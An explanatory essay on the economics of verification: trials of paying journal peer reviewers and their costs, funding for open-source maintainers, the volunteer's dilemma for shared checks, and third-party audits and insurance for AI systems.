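Whoever initially pays for verification may recover the money from someone else. In *Reply to Gorelick and Kunst*, Moles, Bonser and colleagues (2026) doubt that commercial publishers would absorb the cost of paying reviewers, because firms usually pass on much of a cost increase to their customers. Authors could avoid a single publisher that raised its prices to pay reviewers, but if every publisher did so, authors or their funders would probably bear most of the cost.

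### Trials of paying reviewers

A small payment can make reviewers faster. Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014), in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, randomly divided 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* into four groups. One group had six weeks to write a report, another had four, and a third had four weeks and received $100 for meeting the deadline. The journal told the fourth group that it would publish how long each referee took. The shorter deadline alone cut the median review time by about 12 days, and the $100 cut it by another eight. Publishing the times had a smaller effect, mainly on tenured professors. The payment barely changed how many people agreed to review or how good their reports were.

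In *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, Cotton, Alam and colleagues tested a larger payment at *Critical Care Medicine*. From September 2023 to March 2024, the journal alternated between two weeks of offering reviewers $250 and two weeks of offering nothing. The offer raised the share of invitations that produced a review from 42% to 50%. Reviews arrived about a day sooner, and their quality did not change. For every 100 invitations with an offer, the journal paid about $12,500 for 50 reviews, 42 of which it would have received anyway. Each additional review therefore cost roughly $1,600.

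*Biology Open*, a journal run by a nonprofit publisher, reported much larger effects. It first ran a six-month pilot in 2024 with 20 manuscripts and 80 reviewers recruited in advance. EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025) explains that some reviewers received £220 per manuscript and others £600 a quarter for reviewing up to three. In 2025 the journal extended the £220 fee to most papers submitted directly to it. Reviewers get the money only if they deliver a good enough report on time.

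Paid reviewers accepted 67% of invitations and completed 98% of the reviews they accepted, according to Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days*. Under the conventional system the figures were 23% and 87%, so a hundred invitations produced about 66 reviews with payment and 20 without. The average time to a first decision fell from 37.7 working days to 5.5. Editors also gave low scores to fewer reports. Biology Open accepted 59% of papers with paid reviewers and 61% of the others, so payment does not seem to have made reviewers more lenient.

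These figures probably overstate what money alone can do. The paid reviewers had signed contracts before they saw a manuscript, so they were already willing to work quickly. The journal also used conventional review for papers outside the paid reviewers' expertise, and reviewers for such papers may be harder to find in any case. Gorelick (2026), in *Biology Open 2025*, reports 15% more submissions that year but does not attribute the increase to payment. The journal, which Gorelick edits, had also started publishing its reviews and using public criteria.

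### Would payment drive out goodwill?

People sometimes do less when someone offers them a little money for a favor. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, found that unpaid Israeli students raised more in donations than students promised 1% of what they collected. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (2026) raises a similar concern about paying journal reviewers. Good reviewers who now work on the honor system might withdraw if they think their effort is worth more than the fee, and a journal that has started paying probably can't go back to unpaid review.

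The 2014 experiment found no such effect. After the $100 payments ended, the referees who had received them were no slower than those who had worked to the same deadline without pay. But one journal's temporary offer can't show how a profession's habits would change over ten years. Times Higher Education's *Amid high profits and falling wages, peer reviewers must be paid* argues that fees would never be large enough to become the main reason for reviewing. That is probably true, but the Israeli experiment suggests that small payments are the most likely to backfire.

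Moles and colleagues worry more about who would respond to the money. A researcher who needs cash has a reason to accept every invitation, including those outside their field, while a well-paid professor may not notice £220 after tax. *Biology Open* reduces the first problem by recruiting reviewers for their expertise and withholding payment for poor reports. Moles and colleagues would rather use credits, which researchers earn by reviewing and need in order to submit papers. Credits cost no money, but they make reviewing compulsory for authors.

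Payment may also work less well once many journals offer it. *Will Paying Reviewers Ease the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) welcomes the trials but doubts that paid review can scale. A journal that pays may get reviews sooner because reviewers put its manuscripts first, but if every journal paid the same fee, none would have that advantage. Total reviewing time would grow only if the money attracted new reviewers or persuaded existing ones to give up other work.

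King and Worthington found that AI peer reviews, which can cost about a dollar each, were better than those of well-paid experts. A journal with a limited budget might therefore get more from paying an editor to check an AI's criticisms and take responsibility for the decision than from paying three people to write comments.

### What paying every reviewer would cost

Elsevier's figures allow a rough estimate of how many peer reviews its 2025 submissions required. The company received 4.2 million submissions that year and published about 795,000 articles. At Dahl's ratio of 2.49 desk rejections per acceptance, about 53% of those submissions would have gone to reviewers. *Biology Open* sent 45% of its submissions to reviewers. If half of Elsevier's submissions went to reviewers, that is 2.1 million papers, or about 4.6 million reviews at the average of 2.2 per paper used in The Scholarly Kitchen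 (2021).

The University of Utah describes an official American proposal that assumes six hours per review at $50 an hour, or $300. At that rate, Elsevier's reviews would cost

2.1 million × 2.2 × $300 ≈ $1.39 billion a year.

The table compares this with other possible fees. It uses the 2025 revenue and profit of the RELX division that includes Elsevier, converted at $1.32 to the pound.

| Payment per review | Annual cost | Share of revenue | Share of profit |
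|---|---|---|---|
| $100, as at the *Journal of Public Economics* | $0.46 billion | 13% | 34% |
| $250, as at *Critical Care Medicine* | $1.16 billion | 32% | 85% |
| $300, for six hours at $50 | $1.39 billion | 39% | 101% |
| $500, for ten hours at $50 | $2.31 billion | 64% | 169% |

The last row may be closer to the cost of a thorough review, since Rosenfield (2026) estimates in *Is the Present Peer-review System Sustainable?* that a good one takes 10 to 20 hours. Even the $300 fee would use up the division's profit, while paying staff to look up references would take about a tenth of it. Elsevier could therefore afford to relieve reviewers of some tasks, but it could not pay them a modest hourly wage without raising prices, cutting other costs or sending fewer papers to review.

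Industry-wide figures give a similar result. Aczel and colleagues estimate more than 100 million hours for 2020, which would cost at least $5 billion at $50 an hour. That is about a quarter of the value of academic publishing, which a news item quoted by NISO (2025) puts at $19 billion.

The cost per published article depends on how many reviewed papers the journal rejects. The Scholarly Kitchen describes a journal that pays $450 per review and accepts one reviewed paper in four. It pays for 8.8 reviews per published article, which adds $3,960 to the author's bill. Moles and colleagues estimate £3,500, assuming £700 per submission and 20% acceptance. But desk rejections need no reviewers, so the calculation should use only the acceptance rate among reviewed papers. At *Biology Open* that rate was 59%, which brings the cost to about £1,200 per accepted paper.

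Running a payment scheme also costs money. In its second year, paid review cost *Biology Open* an additional £693 to £760 per manuscript. Two reviews at £220 each account for £440 of that, so the rest must have gone on further reviews or administration.

### Public money for reviewers

In July 2025 NIH, the US medical research agency, was planning to cap how much of a grant researchers could spend on publication fees. Its director objected that taxpayers may fund a study and then pay again to read it. One option would have allowed $2,000 per paper, plus $1,000 if the journal paid its reviewers and published their reports. The extra $1,000 would cover 2.2 reviews of the published paper at $300 each, but not the reviews of papers the journal rejected. Under the assumptions used for Elsevier, including those reviews raises the total reviewing cost to about $1,740 per published article.

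ASPET (2025), a pharmacology society that publishes journals, objected that many small societies could not afford to pay reviewers and would have to stop publishing. Large commercial publishers could charge the higher fee, and some were already testing payments to reviewers. The proposal might therefore have rewarded reviewers but also strengthened the companies that had profited from their unpaid work.

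Shaw (2026) warns in *Ready to Publish?* that a proposed federal rule would stop grants from covering publication costs, which already reach $12,850 per article at some journals. Under the rule, universities or authors would have to pay any fee that included reviewers' wages.

### Paying maintainers

In March 2026 Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI together gave $12.5 million for open-source security. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced that two of its initiatives, the Open Source Security Foundation and Alpha-Omega, would manage the money. Alpha-Omega, which funds security work on widely used software, had previously made more than 70 grants totaling over $20 million, paying for audits and for security experts who work directly with projects.

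The donors acknowledge that maintainers lack the means to handle the number of security findings they receive, but their announcement does not divide the $12.5 million between maintainers' time, outside experts and tools. If a full-time maintainer costs $150,000 a year, the money would employ 83 people for a year. Alpha-Omega co-founder Michael Winser wants to bring AI security assistance to "hundreds of thousands of projects". Split among 200,000 projects, the money comes to about $60 each, enough for an hour or less of a programmer's time. It could achieve much more if spent on software that the projects share.

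How funders divide the money matters because a tool that finds flaws can add to maintainers' work. Suppose a $100,000 grant pays for a scan that finds 500 real flaws, and each takes ten hours to confirm, fix and announce. That creates 5,000 hours of work for maintainers. At $75 an hour, the same $100,000 would pay for about 1,330 hours, enough to deal with 133 flaws. The scan may still be worthwhile, since attackers could find the same flaws, but a funder who pays only for the scan leaves volunteers with $375,000 worth of unpaid work.

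A tool that also writes the fixes leaves maintainers less to do. Google's CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025 (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*), though maintainers still had to judge whether each fix was right. In early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began giving maintainers of popular projects free access to general tools, each offering six months of a subscription that normally costs $200 a month. This is worth $1,200 to someone who would have bought it, and it may speed up triage, but it doesn't pay maintainers for the time they spend on reports.

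Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, said in the Linux Foundation's announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem AI tools are causing for security teams. He expected the Open Source Security Foundation's staff to be more useful, since they can help maintainers sort and process reports. This saves maintainers work only if the staff know a project well enough to reject a false report without asking its maintainer.

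Germany uses public funds to pay for open-source maintenance. By late 2024 its Sovereign Tech Agency had invested more than €23 million in about 60 projects, mostly by commissioning specific improvements. In 2025 it started a small fellowship program that pays individual maintainers for their continuing work. The fellowship comes closer to paying for review time, because a fellow can spend an afternoon rejecting bad pull requests without having to produce a new feature. The objection to public funding is that German taxpayers pay for software that the whole world uses.

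Donations also reach projects unevenly. Zorz reports that the Linux Foundation took in about $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, took in $2.4 million. Most companies pay nothing toward checking open-source software, although a Harvard Business School study cited in the same article estimates that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist.

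### Why each user waits for another to pay

A published check is a public good, because any number of people can use the result and it is hard to stop people who didn't pay from using it. Suppose a security review of a program costs $10,000 and is worth $100 to each of 1,000 companies. Together they would gain $100,000, but no single company will spend $10,000 to gain $100.

The problem can persist even when the check would be worthwhile for one company alone. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Let a check cost *c* and be worth *b* to each of *n* companies, with *b* larger than *c*. A company that checks gains *b* − *c*. A company that waits gains *b*, unless none of the others checks. If each company skips the check with probability *q*, the other *n* − 1 all skip it with probability *q*ⁿ⁻¹. Waiting and checking are equally attractive when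 *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*, so the probability that nobody checks is

*q*ⁿ = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

If a check costs $100 and is worth $500 to each company, two companies both skip it 4% of the time. With ten companies, the chance that nobody checks rises to 17%, and it approaches 20% as the group grows. About half the time, two or more of the ten pay for the same check, which wastes money. Real companies can talk to one another, which helps, but thousands of strangers who use the same library usually don't.

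Sharing results would remove much of this duplication. It works best when everyone uses the same version and needs the same answer. If one journal finds that a cited paper does not exist, every other journal can use that result, but a maintainer's decision that a feature doesn't suit a project is of little use elsewhere. Shared results also go out of date when the software changes, and relying on them spreads any mistakes they contain. If one reviewer catches 80% of flaws and everyone trusts that review, the remaining 20% reach every user. A second, fully independent review of the same quality would leave 4%, so it is worth paying for more than one review of widely used software.

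Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" alongside each paper to reduce the work of later checks. It would list the claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions and show which evidence supports which claim, so that a reader could check one part without reconstructing the whole argument. If a blueprint took an author five hours to prepare and saved each careful reader half an hour, ten readers would together save as much time as the author spent. But none of that saved time would go to the author, so journals or funders would probably have to require blueprints.

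Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat verification tools, and reliable records of what turned out to be correct, as public goods. They say experts might not contribute because recording their judgments produces the data that AI companies can use to automate their jobs. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". A public archive of expert checks could thus save a lot of work while reducing the income of the people who supplied it. Paying them for each contribution would be fairer than asking them to volunteer.

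### Audits and insurance

Some companies will pay for verification to protect themselves from losses. Insurance against AI errors already exists on a small scale. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from faulty AI systems through a start-up called Armilla, which assesses each system before the insurers cover it. The same year, some American insurers sought permission to exclude AI-related losses from ordinary business policies. Catalini and colleagues predict a larger market, in which companies sell AI's work with a promise to cover any damage caused by errors in it.

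Insurers benefit from good checking and can charge less to cover checked outputs. But a firm that is liable for only a fifth of the harm it causes needs cover for only that fifth, so it may find insurance cheaper than checking. Insurance therefore encourages verification only as far as the law already makes the firm pay for its errors. Insurers also rely on their customers' losses not happening all at once, and a fault in one popular model could affect thousands of customers in the same week.

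Independent verification organizations are mostly a proposal. A government would license these private bodies to check whether AI systems meet agreed standards. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if such a body had certified their models. Private firms already audit AI systems at the request of developers or buyers. But an audit covers the system as a whole rather than each output, so a lawyer who uses a certified model still has to read the cases it cites.

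An auditor chosen and paid by the company being audited has a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may not be hired again. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured this in Gujarat, India, where factories hired the auditors who reported on their pollution. Auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

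The same conflict could arise when an AI company selects its own evaluator, when a university screens papers by its own staff, or when a journal earns a fee only for the papers it accepts. Under the remedy from Gujarat, the party being checked can still pay, but someone else chooses the checker and sets the fee. A regulator could require AI companies to contribute to such a fund, and an insurer could do the same by refusing to cover systems without an independent audit.
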